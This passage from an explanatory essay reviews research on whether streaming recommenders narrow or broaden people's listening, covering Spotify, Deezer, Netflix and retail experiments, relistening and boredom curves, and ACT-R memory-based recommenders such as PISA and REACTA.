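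Villermet and colleagues chose not to use distances in an embedding. Engineers build embeddings to find a song's near neighbours, so the researchers doubt that comparing the distance between metal and jazz with the distance between jazz and classical music means much. They also point out that people with broad tastes can have several centres of interest far apart, which a single average describes poorly. Ben's taste vector has this problem, and so the GS-score has it too, although the score does reflect that his songs are far from the average.

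The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. Villermet and colleagues compared Deezer's listeners with French radio, and the dance and pop stations NRJ and Fun Radio had a dispersion of only 0.03 and 0.04. Next to those, even very organic listeners look adventurous. But FIP, an eclectic public station, reached 0.60, well above any group of Deezer users. (A station that plays twelve songs an hour gets through about 105,000 plays a year, against 5,900 for the average subscriber in the study, so repetition is much harder for it to avoid. That makes FIP's figure more impressive and NRJ's a little less damning.)

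### Broad listeners in a uniform country

Measuring individuals can also lead to different conclusions than measuring whole populations. In *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, Lee, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) analysed about 250 million plays by 2.5 million Deezer users in France, Brazil and Germany over four weeks in March 2023. They measured how broadly each person listened with a version of the GS-score, rescaled so that 100 is the most diverse.

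For each area, they also pooled samples of 1,000 streams and calculated how many equally popular songs would produce the same spread of plays. They call this between-individual diversity because it is high when residents have few songs in common. It is a measure of collective diversity, since it describes how evenly the pooled plays are spread across songs.

| | Average individual breadth | Equivalent number of equally popular songs |
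| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 39.5 | 886 |
| Germany | 39.1 | 962 |
| France | 39.0 | 936 |

Individual Brazilians listened slightly more broadly than people in the other countries, but they had more songs in common with their neighbours. Brazil would therefore rank first for diversity in a study of individuals and last in a study of pooled plays. The individual differences are small, but they show that Brazilians weren't narrower listeners even though their country's listening was more uniform.

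Within each country, both measures rose with an area's population. Parisians, for example, had less of their listening in common than people in Orne, a small area in western France. The pattern in pooled listening remained after Lee and colleagues accounted for regional differences in the use of recommendations. Differences in age, income, education and immigration explained only part of the effect of city size.

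In all three countries, the breadth of individuals' listening grew with age through the teens and early twenties, peaked in the late twenties and then declined. A 35-year-old who notices that her listening has narrowed since she joined Spotify may just be following the usual pattern. But the data come from a single month, so they can't separate the effect of getting older from differences between generations.

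### What changes when people start streaming

*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) compares streaming with earlier ways of listening. Its data come from a service that logs what people play across many devices and programs, including iTunes and Windows Media Player, so the records cover what people listened to both before and after they joined Spotify.

Datta and colleagues found 507 people who took up Spotify between May 2014 and August 2015, and 1,471 who never did. The two groups already differed, so the researchers paired 448 adopters with non-adopters whose earlier habits were similar. They then calculated how much each adopter's listening changed and subtracted the change in the matched group over the same weeks. This method, called *difference in differences*, removes the effects of fixed differences between people and of trends that affect everybody. It still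 assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had joined Spotify.

| Change after joining Spotify | First two weeks | After about six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Songs played per week, on all platforms | +132% | +49% |
| Different artists per week | +62% | +32% |
| Different songs per week | +49% | +31% |
| Different genres per week | +43% | +22% |

People also divided their listening more evenly among artists, and the 100 most popular artists in their region made up a smaller share of the artists they played. The share of artists who were new to them rose from 15% to about 18% in the long run. They were less likely to play a typical new artist again, but they played their favourite new songs more than before, relative to their overall favourites. The share of new artists rose more among people who had concentrated on few artists before joining, which suggests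 that the price of music had kept them from trying more.

The same people look less diverse when diversity is measured as artists per play. Plays rose by 49% and different artists by 32%, so the number of artists per play fell by about 11%. This figure is rough because the figure for plays includes weeks without any listening and the figure for artists doesn't. Anna would hear more artists each week and also hear each of them more often. Most people would call that broader listening, but it scores as more repetitive on a ratio like dispersion.

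People chose whether to join Spotify, so a change in someone's life might have led them both to join and to explore more music. Datta and colleagues checked for this by comparing early adopters with people who joined later, who presumably had similar reasons for joining. The increase in the number of artists early adopters played was almost the same as in the original comparison. The sample was unusual, however. Its members had signed up to a service that tracks listening, about three quarters were men, and the adopters' average age was 22.

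The study measures the effect of gaining access to some 30 million songs for a flat fee, and recommendation is only one part of that effect. Someone who buys downloads pays to try each new artist, while a Spotify user can try another at no extra cost. Datta and colleagues think this price change was a major cause, although they believe personalised recommendations may also have mattered. Spotify launched Discover Weekly less than two weeks before their data end, and the results barely changed when they left out the final months, in which Spotify had improved its recommendations. Their results therefore come from a period when Spotify personalised much less than it does today.

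People can also each listen to more varied music while becoming more alike. In *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity*, a Marketing Science Institute working paper, Knox and Datta (2023) investigated whether people who join Spotify converge on the artists it promotes. A summary on the institute's site, *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, reports that streaming algorithms appear to make people's listening more similar and to favour promoted artists. It adds that streaming expands listening overall and leaves aggregate diversity largely unchanged.

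### Streaming and social class in France

In *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used a 2018 French survey to compare people who stream music with people who don't. Of the 7,968 respondents who listened to music, 1,953 used streaming. The streamers were 40 years old on average, compared with 54 for the rest, and 21% had a graduate degree, compared with 8%. Younger and more educated people might have had different tastes anyway, so we could learn little about the effect of streaming by comparing the two groups directly.

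Coavoux and Aussant therefore built a comparison group that resembled the streaming users on dozens of characteristics, including income, education, parents' jobs, internet use and how many kinds of music the respondents and their parents listened to when the respondents were 12. They left out people aged 20 or under because streaming might already have influenced their childhood habits.

Streaming users reported more varied tastes than the matched group, but for music the difference was small. In an earlier preprint, also titled *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, it was 0.2 genres, compared with 0.6 for films and 1.2 for TV shows. The effect on music also depended on how the researchers measured it and what they adjusted for. According to the supplement to the published article, the difference in the number of music genres people *liked* wasn't statistically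 significant in the main analysis. It became significant when Coavoux and Aussant stopped adjusting for other uses of digital technology, or when they kept those adjustments but included respondents aged 15 to 20.

This is evidence against a strong filter bubble, in which streaming would leave people listening to noticeably fewer kinds of music. It can't rule out milder narrowing, because someone who used to split her time equally between punk and jazz and now plays jazz 95% of the time could still tell a survey that she listens to both. As with any matched comparison, people who chose to stream may also have been more curious about music in ways the survey didn't measure.

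Coavoux and Aussant also found that streaming widened the gap in cultural variety between the working classes and the elite. Part of the reason may be that educated people were more likely to stream. From the survey's figures, well over 40% of music listeners with a graduate degree were streaming, compared with about 13% of those who hadn't finished high school. Even if streaming broadened every user's taste by the same amount, it would have broadened the taste of the educated more as a group. French sociologists care about this because broad taste is a marker of upper-middle-class status, so a technology that makes the average person's listening more varied can still increase inequality.

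Coavoux and Aussant suggest that technology affects taste more by changing cultural markets than by changing how people experience culture. That would fit the larger effect on TV if streaming expanded the choice of shows more than the choice of music, which people could already get from radio, CDs and downloads. It would also make the French result weak evidence about the effect of recommendation, because a service with the same catalogue and no recommendations might have broadened people's tastes just as much.

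## What randomised experiments show about narrowing

A randomised experiment avoids the weakness of matched comparisons because chance decides who gets which recommendations. If the groups are large, each should have about the same mix of adventurous and cautious listeners.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a randomised experiment that Spotify ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. The participants were 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Each saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try", containing ten shows, near the top of the app's home page. For 405,401 people, a neural network chose the shows using their music listening history and demographic information. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own gender, age group and country. The shelf disappeared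 once someone had played or followed any podcast.

Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of recommending podcasts chosen for each user instead of those most popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased the number of people who played at least one podcast by 36.3% and the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%.

### How average diversity can rise while listening narrows

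Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity with entropy, like the genre entropy described earlier, but over Spotify's 13 podcast categories and with natural logarithms:

H = −Σ s ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's streams in one category. H is 0 if all their streams are in a single category and 1.39 if they are split evenly between four. If a podcast has several category tags, each stream counts partly towards each of them.

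Averaged over all users, entropy was 21.2% higher in the personalised group, but among people who played at least one podcast, it was 11.5% lower. The figures differ because someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of 0, so getting more people to listen raises the overall average even if each listener sticks to fewer categories. With 36.3% more listeners and 11.5% less entropy per listener, the overall average should rise by about 21% (1.363 × 0.885 ≈ 1.21).

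The second figure can mislead as well as the first. The personalised group's listeners include people who would have ignored a shelf of popular shows, so the two groups' listeners are no longer comparable. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people and personalisation narrows nobody's listening.

| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would listen either way | 60 people, entropy 0.60 | 60 people, entropy 0.60 |
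| Would listen only if personalised | 20 people, no listening | 20 people, entropy 0.40 |
| Would never listen | 920 people | 920 people |
| Average among those who listened | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average among all 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.044 |

Entropy falls by 8% among listeners and rises by 22% among all users, although listening is exactly as diverse as before among the 60 people who would have listened anyway.

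### The people who would have listened anyway

*Principal stratification* deals with this by grouping people according to what they would do under each condition. *Always-takers* would play a podcast with either shelf, *compliers* only with the personalised one, and *never-takers* with neither. Only always-takers would listen to podcasts under both conditions, so they are the only group whose podcast listening could become narrower or broader.

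Nobody can observe these types, because each person sees only one shelf. Holtz and colleagues assume that personalisation doesn't put anyone off listening. Everyone who listened in the popular group must then be an always-taker, while the listeners in the personalised group are a mixture of always-takers and compliers. They used age, gender and account age to estimate how likely each person in the mixture was to be an always-taker, and gave more weight to the people who were more likely to be one.

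By this method, personalisation reduced the diversity of listening, measured as entropy, by 11.3% among always-takers, who would have played podcasts with or without it. Always-takers also played slightly fewer podcasts, so the whole increase in streaming came from compliers, who played podcasts only if their recommendations were personalised. Compliers played about 1.5 podcasts each.

The method also assumes that, among people of the same age, gender and account age, always-takers and compliers have equally varied listening on average, which isn't true in the invented example. These three traits also explain less than 1% of the variation in who played a podcast, so the weights probably did little to separate the two types. That may be why the adjusted figure is so close to the unadjusted 11.5%. Still, the mixture of people could account for the entire fall only if compliers' entropy were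 about 43% lower than always-takers'. That is a large gap, so some of the narrowing is probably real.

Another doubt concerns the category tags, because a single show's tags strongly affect entropy when people play only one or two podcasts. The podcast *World's Best Parents* has four tags, so a person who plays nothing else scores 1.39. A person who plays three different shows tagged only "True Crime" scores 0. If the neural network tended to pick specialised shows with fewer tags, entropy would fall even if everyone played the same number of podcasts as before. Holtz and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall comes from this, although they argue that fewer tags usually indicate less varied content.

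### Further apart, at least for a while

Holtz and colleagues measured how much listeners differed from one another by comparing each listener's mix of categories with the average mix for their group. The difference was 6% greater with personalisation. Streams were also spread more evenly over the 1,000 most popular podcasts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.64 instead of 0.69, so collective diversity rose.

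Pariser feared this pattern, in which each person's listening becomes narrower and differs more from other people's. It is less surprising given the comparison group, in which every Chilean woman aged 25 to 29 saw the same ten shows. The two changes are also partly connected, because someone who plays only comedy is usually further from the average mix than someone who plays comedy and news.

The podcasts people found for themselves may also have become less diverse. Among people who played podcasts from outside the home page, such as through search or their library, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues warn that this isn't a causal estimate, because personalisation also increased the number of people who listened this way by 12.6%. And because the shelf disappeared after the first play, someone who liked a recommended show might have searched for the next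 episode without starting to look for different kinds of podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until mid-July. The differences shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some vanished, which suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions don't permanently change what people play. The later weeks are harder to interpret because in late May Spotify gave the personalised shelf to everybody, including the people who had seen popular shows, which may itself have made the groups more alike.

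These results may not apply to music. The participants were new to podcasts on Spotify, whereas most music listeners have old favourites and playlists to go back to. Spotify also chose the recommendations before the experiment began and didn't update them, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a system retrains on the plays it has caused. Even with updates, two weeks would have been a short time to see the effect.

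### Shopping and news

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) found almost the opposite pattern in shopping. They used data from 1,138,238 visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013. Most visitors saw no recommendations. One group saw products that other people had viewed as well as the item they were looking at, and another saw products that other people had bought as well as that item.

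Both kinds of recommendation made total purchases more concentrated. With purchase-based recommendations, the five most popular product subcategories accounted for 14.5% of purchases, compared with 10.0% without recommendations. Niche products sold more but lost market share because popular products gained even more.

Individual shoppers didn't clearly narrow their purchases and, if anything, combined more kinds of product. Shoppers without recommendations combined each of the top five subcategories with 36 others on average, while those with purchase-based recommendations combined each with 52. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more, but that similar people explored the same things.

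Their direct measure of individual diversity was weak, however. They calculated each shopper's Gini coefficient over all the site's subcategories. There were hundreds of these, so anyone who bought only one or two things scored close to 1. The average was about 0.998 in every group, so a change in anyone's habits would be hard to detect.

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, found that personalisation narrowed what individuals read on a major German news site. Their experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. An editor normally ordered the articles on the home page. On randomly chosen visits, an algorithm filled the fourth position with the article it predicted the reader was most likely to click, picking from about 80 the editor had already selected for the page.

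Claussen and colleagues measured concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of each category's share of a reader's clicks. It is 1 if all the clicks go to one category and 0.25 if they are split evenly among four. Personalisation raised the average reader's HHI for clicks on the fourth position by 6%. The effect was larger for people whose reading was narrow before the experiment.

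The effect also grew with the number of visits. The algorithm updated its predictions daily from what people clicked, so the feedback loop may explain this. But people who visit a news site hundreds of times may also respond differently to personalisation from the start. The fourth position received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so a 6% rise there is weak evidence about readers' overall news diet.

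### Two studies of Netflix

Recommendation technology has improved since those experiments. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a model to the viewing of about two million American subscribers in February and March 2025. The model scores each title based on the viewer's past choices and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The researchers then changed which titles received the bonus and recalculated what people would watch.

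| Replacement for the current recommender | Chance of watching anything that day | HHI of all viewing | Gini coefficient of all viewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. With a simpler recommender, the 42.5% rise in the HHI would reduce this number by about 30%, a large loss of collective diversity. The Gini coefficient would barely change, because it compares all of the roughly 7,000 titles, and most of them have small audiences whichever recommender Netflix uses. The HHI squares each title's share, so it depends mainly on the biggest hits.

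These results are simulated. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment that promoted some types of title at the expense of others, and its predictions of where viewers would go instead correlated at 0.86 with what happened. This is good support for the model's predictions about modest changes, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change. The simulation also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so it may exaggerate the method's faults.

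*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix experiment on 8.56 million subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement made during that time. None of the improvements was meant to promote less popular titles.

Improvements to the recommender reduced the concentration of recommendations, measured by the HHI, by 5.7% and the concentration of plays by 1.2%. Plays shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to those in the middle, with little change for the least popular half. Aridor and colleagues think this is because a better system needs less data to find a title's audience. Hits already reach the people who want them, and obscure titles still have too few viewers for the system to learn from.

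The number of different titles per person also rose by 1.2%, while total plays rose by 0.6%, so individual viewing became slightly more varied by that count. The experiment didn't measure how similar each person's titles were to one another, so the increase could come from people watching eleven crime dramas instead of ten.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Personalised recommendations compared with | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
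| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts | Fell | Rose |
| Canadian retailer, 2013 | No recommendations | No clear change | Fell |
| German news site, 2017–18 | An editor's choice | Fell in one position | Not reported |
| Netflix, 2025 | An older version of the recommender | Slightly more titles | Rose |

Much of the disagreement about collective diversity could come from what personalisation is compared with. Suppose that 100 people would play 40 different podcasts between them with no shelf, 25 with a personalised shelf and 10 with a shelf of popular shows. Personalisation would then reduce collective diversity compared with no shelf, but more than double it compared with the popular shelf. The findings of Spotify's experiment and the retailer's could therefore both be true of the same recommender.

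The experiments tested different recommenders, though. Systems that learn from what people bought together often suggest complementary products, so a shopper looking at a desktop computer might see speakers, which are in a different subcategory. Spotify's network picked the shows that best matched a person's existing interests. It makes sense that suggesting complementary products would encourage people to mix categories and matching existing interests would not. Twelve years of technical progress also separate the retailer's experiment from the one at Netflix, and the Netflix simulation suggests that older methods concentrate viewing more.

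The experiments also used different measures, with Spotify's calculating entropy over categories and Netflix's counting titles. Such measures can disagree, as they did for Anna's month of soul and metal. An experiment would need to measure both repetition and the distance between songs, across recommended and chosen listening combined, to settle whether recommendations narrow music listening.

The 2026 live experiments at Yandex and YouTube Music and the earlier ranking test by Anderson and colleagues mostly measured engagement, so they don't show whether the average person heard a wider range of music.

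### When listeners can see what is popular

An older experiment did use music, although it had no personalised recommendations. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a music market where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard before. Only some participants could see what earlier ones had chosen.

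Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal, so collective diversity fell. Stronger influence also made success harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

An early lead can determine which of two equally good songs becomes a hit. Suppose the first few visitors happen to download one of them. If later visitors can see that, more of them try the leading song, and its lead grows. With different early visitors, the other song might have become the hit. When visitors can't see one another's choices, an early lead doesn't influence anyone, and the songs should finish closer together.

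A shelf of popular podcasts also tells listeners what other people chose, and a recommender that favours popular songs can have the same effect without showing any numbers. Personalisation may weaken this effect by sending different people to different songs, as it did with podcasts on Spotify. But if the system learns from what similar listeners played, chance early plays could still decide which song a whole group of them hears.

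## Repeated listening, boredom and the return of old favourites

People replay songs far more often than they rewatch films. In *Predicting Music Relistening Behavior Using the ACT-R Framework*, Reiter-Haas, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2021) examined 1.7 million plays that 150 Last.fm users logged in 2019. On average, 66% of a user's plays were repeats. The true share must be higher, because a song's first play in 2019 counted as new even if the user had loved it for years.

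Researchers at Deezer report even more repetition. In *Transformers Meet ACT-R*, repeats made up 72% of the songs in a set of Last.fm listening sessions and 89% in a set from Deezer. In *Beyond the past* (Tran, Sguerra and colleagues, 2025), the figure was 84% for a year of Deezer data. Both Deezer datasets include only 50,000 popular songs, and the one with 89% repeats covers only people with at least 250 sessions in six months. These restrictions probably raise the figures. But the 84% comes entirely from songs that listeners chose themselves, so a recommender that kept playing old songs can't directly explain it.

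Listeners still hear new music. The Last.fm users in the 2019 sample averaged 11,242 plays that year, so the third that weren't repeats came to about ten songs a day.

### Why liking rises and then falls

In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, random shapes and Chinese-like characters, and found that they tended to prefer the ones they had seen most (Derek Thompson in the Atlantic, reposted as *The Cool Code* by Low, 2017). Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*. It can make people like a song they have only half heard in supermarkets. The effect weakens or disappears when people realise they are being shown the same thing repeatedly.

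Liking for a song can't keep rising with every play, or everyone's favourite would be the one they had heard most. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a song becomes more pleasant as it grows familiar, but also more tedious. The pleasure of familiarity matters more at first and the tedium later, so a graph of liking against number of plays looks like an upside-down U.

The evidence for this *inverted U* in music is mixed. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports that Chmiel and Schubert (2017) reviewed over a century of research on music preference and found that 50 of 57 studies fitted the curve. But they also counted studies in which liking only rose or only fell, since participants might not have reached the peak or might have started beyond it, so few results could have counted against the curve. *Discovery Dynamics* also describes a 2017 meta-analysis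 by Montoya and others, which fitted 268 curves from 81 articles. Liking followed an inverted U overall, but the fitted curve for sounds fell first and then rose.

### New albums in the play logs

Sguerra and colleagues looked for the curve in the logs of a leading streaming service, presumably Deezer, where all three researchers worked. They chose seven albums released on 19 November 2021, with 124 tracks in total, and followed listeners for two months. To see the whole curve, they kept only the 125,000 users who had started at least one of these tracks 40 times. They counted a play as a sign of interest if it lasted at least 30 seconds.

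Interest rose over the first few plays, peaked and then slowly declined. To locate the peak, the researchers fitted this formula, in which x is the number of the play:

z = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

The model converts z into a probability using a bell curve. The value of z is highest at 12 plays (x = 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002) = 12).

| Play number | z | Chance of listening past 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
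| 2 | 0.804 | 78.9% |
| 12 | 0.824 | 79.5% |
| 40 | 0.667 | 74.8% |

The fitted rise is only about half a percentage point, while the fall is nearly five. The real rise may be steeper, since the researchers say their formula can't fully match the lopsided shape of the data. Their sample is also mostly fans. Someone who tired of an Adele song after six plays never reached 40, so the curve leaves out the people who got bored fastest.

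For comparison, Sguerra and colleagues looked at 30 rock albums that were at least 25 years old, including *Let It Be* and *Nevermind*. Interest in these fell slowly from the start, as expected if most listeners already knew the songs.

How interest rose and fell with repeated plays also depended on the song and the listener. Interest in four tracks from Adele's album *30* peaked after different numbers of plays. People aged 21 and under were less interested in the new songs at first than older listeners were, but they warmed to them more and then lost interest faster. A service that judges a new song by one play could therefore underestimate how much people will come to like it, especially young listeners.

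### Songs that outlast boredom

Boredom with a song can be temporary. Kapoor and colleagues (2015) studied how people's interest in familiar items can recover after a gap. Benson and others, cited by Sguerra and colleagues, found that the gaps between replays of an item tend to grow, and interpreted this as increasing boredom. But a song that someone plays daily in March, weekly in May and twice a year after that may still be one of their favourites.

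People can play some songs a great many times and still enjoy them. *Extreme re-listening* (Conrad, Corey and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 204 people about the song they were playing most at the time. About 86% played it daily or a few times a week, and 60% had played it several times in a row, according to the University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Listening to the same songs on a loop* (2018). The World Economic Forum (2018) puts the average number of plays at more than 300. People played bittersweet songs more often than happy or relaxing ones and felt more deeply connected to them, according to Fradera's *Psychologists have explored why we sometimes like listening to the same song* (2018).

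The play counts in the survey are people's own estimates, and a few very high ones could pull up the average. Asking about a current favourite also leaves out the songs people got sick of. Most people have only a few songs they could happily play 300 times, so the survey is compatible with a peak at 12 plays for a typical new song.

Many of the songs people return to come from their youth. In *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes* (1989), Holbrook and Schindler played old hits to listeners of different ages, who tended to prefer songs that had been popular when they were about 24. Exposure may explain part of this, because people hear the hits of their youth very often. In *Cascading Reminiscence Bumps in Popular Music* (2013), Krumhansl and Zupnick found that young adults also had strong memories of, and liking for, music from their parents' youth.

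A listening history often misses this period entirely. Someone who joined Spotify at 45 may have played her favourite album hundreds of times on cassette, but Spotify has no record that she likes it until she searches for it.

### A theory of memory

Some recommenders predict which songs people will replay using ACT-R (*Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational*), the psychologist John Anderson's general theory of human cognition. Part of the theory describes how easily a memory comes to mind, which it calls *activation*. These recommenders treat each song as a memory and rank songs by their activation.

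The most important part of activation is the *base level*, which is higher for songs the listener has played often or recently:

B = Σ (time since play)^−d

The sum includes every play of the song, and d sets how quickly a play loses weight. With d at 0.5, the usual value in ACT-R, and time measured in days, a play adds 1 to the sum after one day, 0.5 after four days and 0.1 after a hundred.

Suppose Anna played a song 100 times ten years ago and hasn't played it since. Each of those plays now counts for about 0.0166, so the song scores 1.66. She played a new song five times four days ago, for a score of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If she had also played the old song once yesterday, that would add 1, and the old song would lead 2.66 to 2.5. A week later, if she had played neither again, the old song would still lead, 2.01 to 1.51.

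The replay moves the old song ahead at once, but even without it the old song would be ahead a week later, by 1.65 to 1.51. Over that week, the old song's plays lose almost no weight because they age only from 3,650 days to 3,657, while the new song's plays age from four days to eleven and lose 40% of their weight. In this way, a system that has kept the old plays can relearn an old favourite from one replay.

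The result also depends on d. Reiter-Haas and colleagues estimated it from how long Last.fm users waited before replaying a track. Using gaps of up to a week, they got 0.86, and using all the gaps in 2019, they got 1.737. With these values, the same two songs score as follows:

| Value of d | Day after the replay: old song | Day after the replay: new song | A week later: old song | A week later: new song |
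| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.01 | 1.51 |
| 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1.737 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With either fitted value, the 100 old plays have almost no weight, and the old song is behind after a week. But we can't use either value to work out how a song should fade over ten years, because one year of data can't contain a ten-year gap.

The base level also doesn't account for boredom. If Anna played a song 50 times yesterday, it scores 50 today, even though she may never want to hear it again. The formula describes how easily she would remember the song, and the inverted U suggests that this is different from how much she would enjoy it.

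### Spreading and partial matching

Activation also depends on what the listener is playing now. *Spreading* raises the activation of songs that often appear in the same sessions as the latest song. Reiter-Haas and colleagues calculate it by dividing how often a song appears in sessions with the latest song by how often that song appears in sessions overall.

Suppose Anna has just played Nina Simone. A Bill Withers song appears in 20% of her sessions with Simone but only 5% of all her sessions, so its ratio is 4. A current hit appears in 66% of her sessions with Simone and 60% of all her sessions, so its ratio is 1.1. Anna plays the hit far more often, but the Withers song has a stronger connection to Simone. Spreading can therefore bring back an old song that Anna hasn't played recently, as long as she plays something she used to play in the same sessions.

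*Partial matching* gives higher scores to songs that resemble the one just played, even if the listener has never played them together. For example, playing one soul ballad raises the score of another. Reiter-Haas and colleagues measured resemblance by converting users' tags for each track, such as genre labels, into a vector and taking the inner product of the two tracks' vectors.

The model has two more parts. *Valuation* starts at zero and, after each play, moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a reward, such as the share of the track the person heard. *Noise* is a random number that stands for unpredictable behaviour. The model rescales each part so that its values across all candidate songs add up to 1, which stops any single part from dominating, and then adds the parts together.

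### How well memory predicts replays

Reiter-Haas and colleagues moved through each person's listening history one play at a time, predicting the rest of the current session at each step, for a total of 811,025 predictions. If eight different tracks remained, each method predicted eight, and its score was the share it got right. They also checked how often each method's top choice was the next track played.

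| Method | Rest of session | Next track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial matching | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Random choice from recent history | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Most played tracks | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| Spreading | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Most recent tracks | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| Base level, with d = 0.5 | 10.4% | 2.5% |
| Base level, spreading and valuation | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| Track that usually follows the last one | 3.8% | 15.9% |

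The best combination of memory components beat a simple list of recent tracks by about one percentage point. It was much worse at predicting the next track than a method that only learned which track usually follows which, probably because people often play albums and playlists in order.

The test also gave the model only the past week of listening. If Anna replayed her ten-year-old favourite yesterday, this version would count one play of it and five of the new song, and rank the new song first. The experiment supports ACT-R as a way to predict short-term repetition, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict a listener's return to a song after years.

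### PISA and new songs

A system that recommends only from memory cannot suggest new songs. *Transformers Meet ACT-R* describes PISA, which learns from repetition but can recommend any song in its catalogue. For each past session, PISA averages the song embeddings, giving more weight to songs with high activation. A transformer turns the sequence of sessions into a short-term taste vector. PISA combines this with a long-term vector based on the 20 songs with the highest base level, then recommends the songs that best match the combined vector.

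The researchers compared PISA with ten other methods. Each method predicted the ten songs in a person's next session from 20 earlier sessions on Last.fm or 30 on Deezer. The table shows the percentage of songs each method predicted correctly, for all songs and for songs the person hadn't played before.

| Method | Last.fm, all songs | Last.fm, new songs | Deezer, all songs | Deezer, new songs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
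| The listener's most played songs | 8.1 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| ACT-R, replays only | 9.1 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| TIFU-KNN (repetition among similar users) | 8.7 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| SASRec (transformer without a model of repetition) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| PISA | 11.8 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

PISA found 29% more songs than the best alternative on Last.fm and 8% more on Deezer, but still only about one song in ten. On Last.fm, the replay-only method was better at finding repeats (15.8% against 12.2%), so PISA's lead there came from new songs. Repeats made up a smaller share of PISA's recommendations than of real sessions, at 62% against 72% on Last.fm and 85% against 89% on Deezer.

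During training, the base-level component of PISA got the largest weight, and the weight for partial matching fell to zero. The song embeddings came from how people group songs, so resemblance between songs probably added little to what spreading activation already captured. The researchers acknowledge that PISA has no explicit model of curiosity.

Tran and colleagues built a successor, REACTA, which estimates how strongly an unheard song would register in a listener's memory. A new song may feel familiar from the start to someone who often plays songs that sound like it. REACTA learns how activation relates to a song's audio and the listener's recent sessions, and uses this to give new songs a base level and a spreading score.

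Researchers tested REACTA on nearly 900 million plays that more than four million Deezer users had chosen for themselves over a year. They left out recommended plays to reduce the influence of Deezer's algorithms and because people may pay less attention to music they didn't pick. On a measure that rewards placing the right new songs near the top, REACTA scored 3.30%, compared with 2.36% for PISA. The share of repeats in REACTA's recommendations was within 0.1 percentage points of the share in people's sessions.

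Overall, however, the older method that recommends only replays was the most accurate. Repeats made up 84% of the data, so a system can recommend no new music and still have the highest total accuracy. A company that chose a recommender by this measure would pick one that never introduces listeners to songs they haven't played before.

### Did a bug improve Discover Weekly?

People who favour mixing old songs into recommendations often tell a story about Discover Weekly. Spotify meant the playlist to contain only unfamiliar music, but a bug let in some songs that listeners already knew, and they supposedly liked it better that way.

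The earliest dated version comes from Spotify itself. In *What made Discover Weekly one of our most successful feature launches*, Lindblom (2015) says the bug "ended up staying in" because one or two recognisable things seemed to build trust in the playlist. She gives no engagement figures. Matthew Ogle, who helped create Discover Weekly and worked with Lindblom on her post, gives a slightly different account in Stuff's *The 7 secrets of Spotify's Discover Weekly*. He says the team fixed the bug, realised that 30 completely unfamiliar songs were daunting, and put some familiarity back.

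In Thompson's Atlantic article, Ogle says that people engaged with the playlist less after the fix. In a later talk, reproduced in GoTranscript's *Exploring the Balance of Familiarity and Novelty in Design and Human Preferences*, Thompson says engagement "plummeted". In Semancik's *Convenient personalization or death of organic discovery* (2026), Josh Antonuccio of Ohio University says engagement had "spiked" when known songs slipped in. None of these accounts gives a number.

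The bug was probably real, and Ogle was in a position to know whether engagement fell. But he says the discovery came from an internal test, and Lindblom warns that Spotify's employees are "extreme music fans" who don't represent ordinary users well. The story is an anecdote about a few familiar songs or artists that helped people trust the rest of a list of 30, so it doesn't support filling a radio station with songs the listener has already saved.

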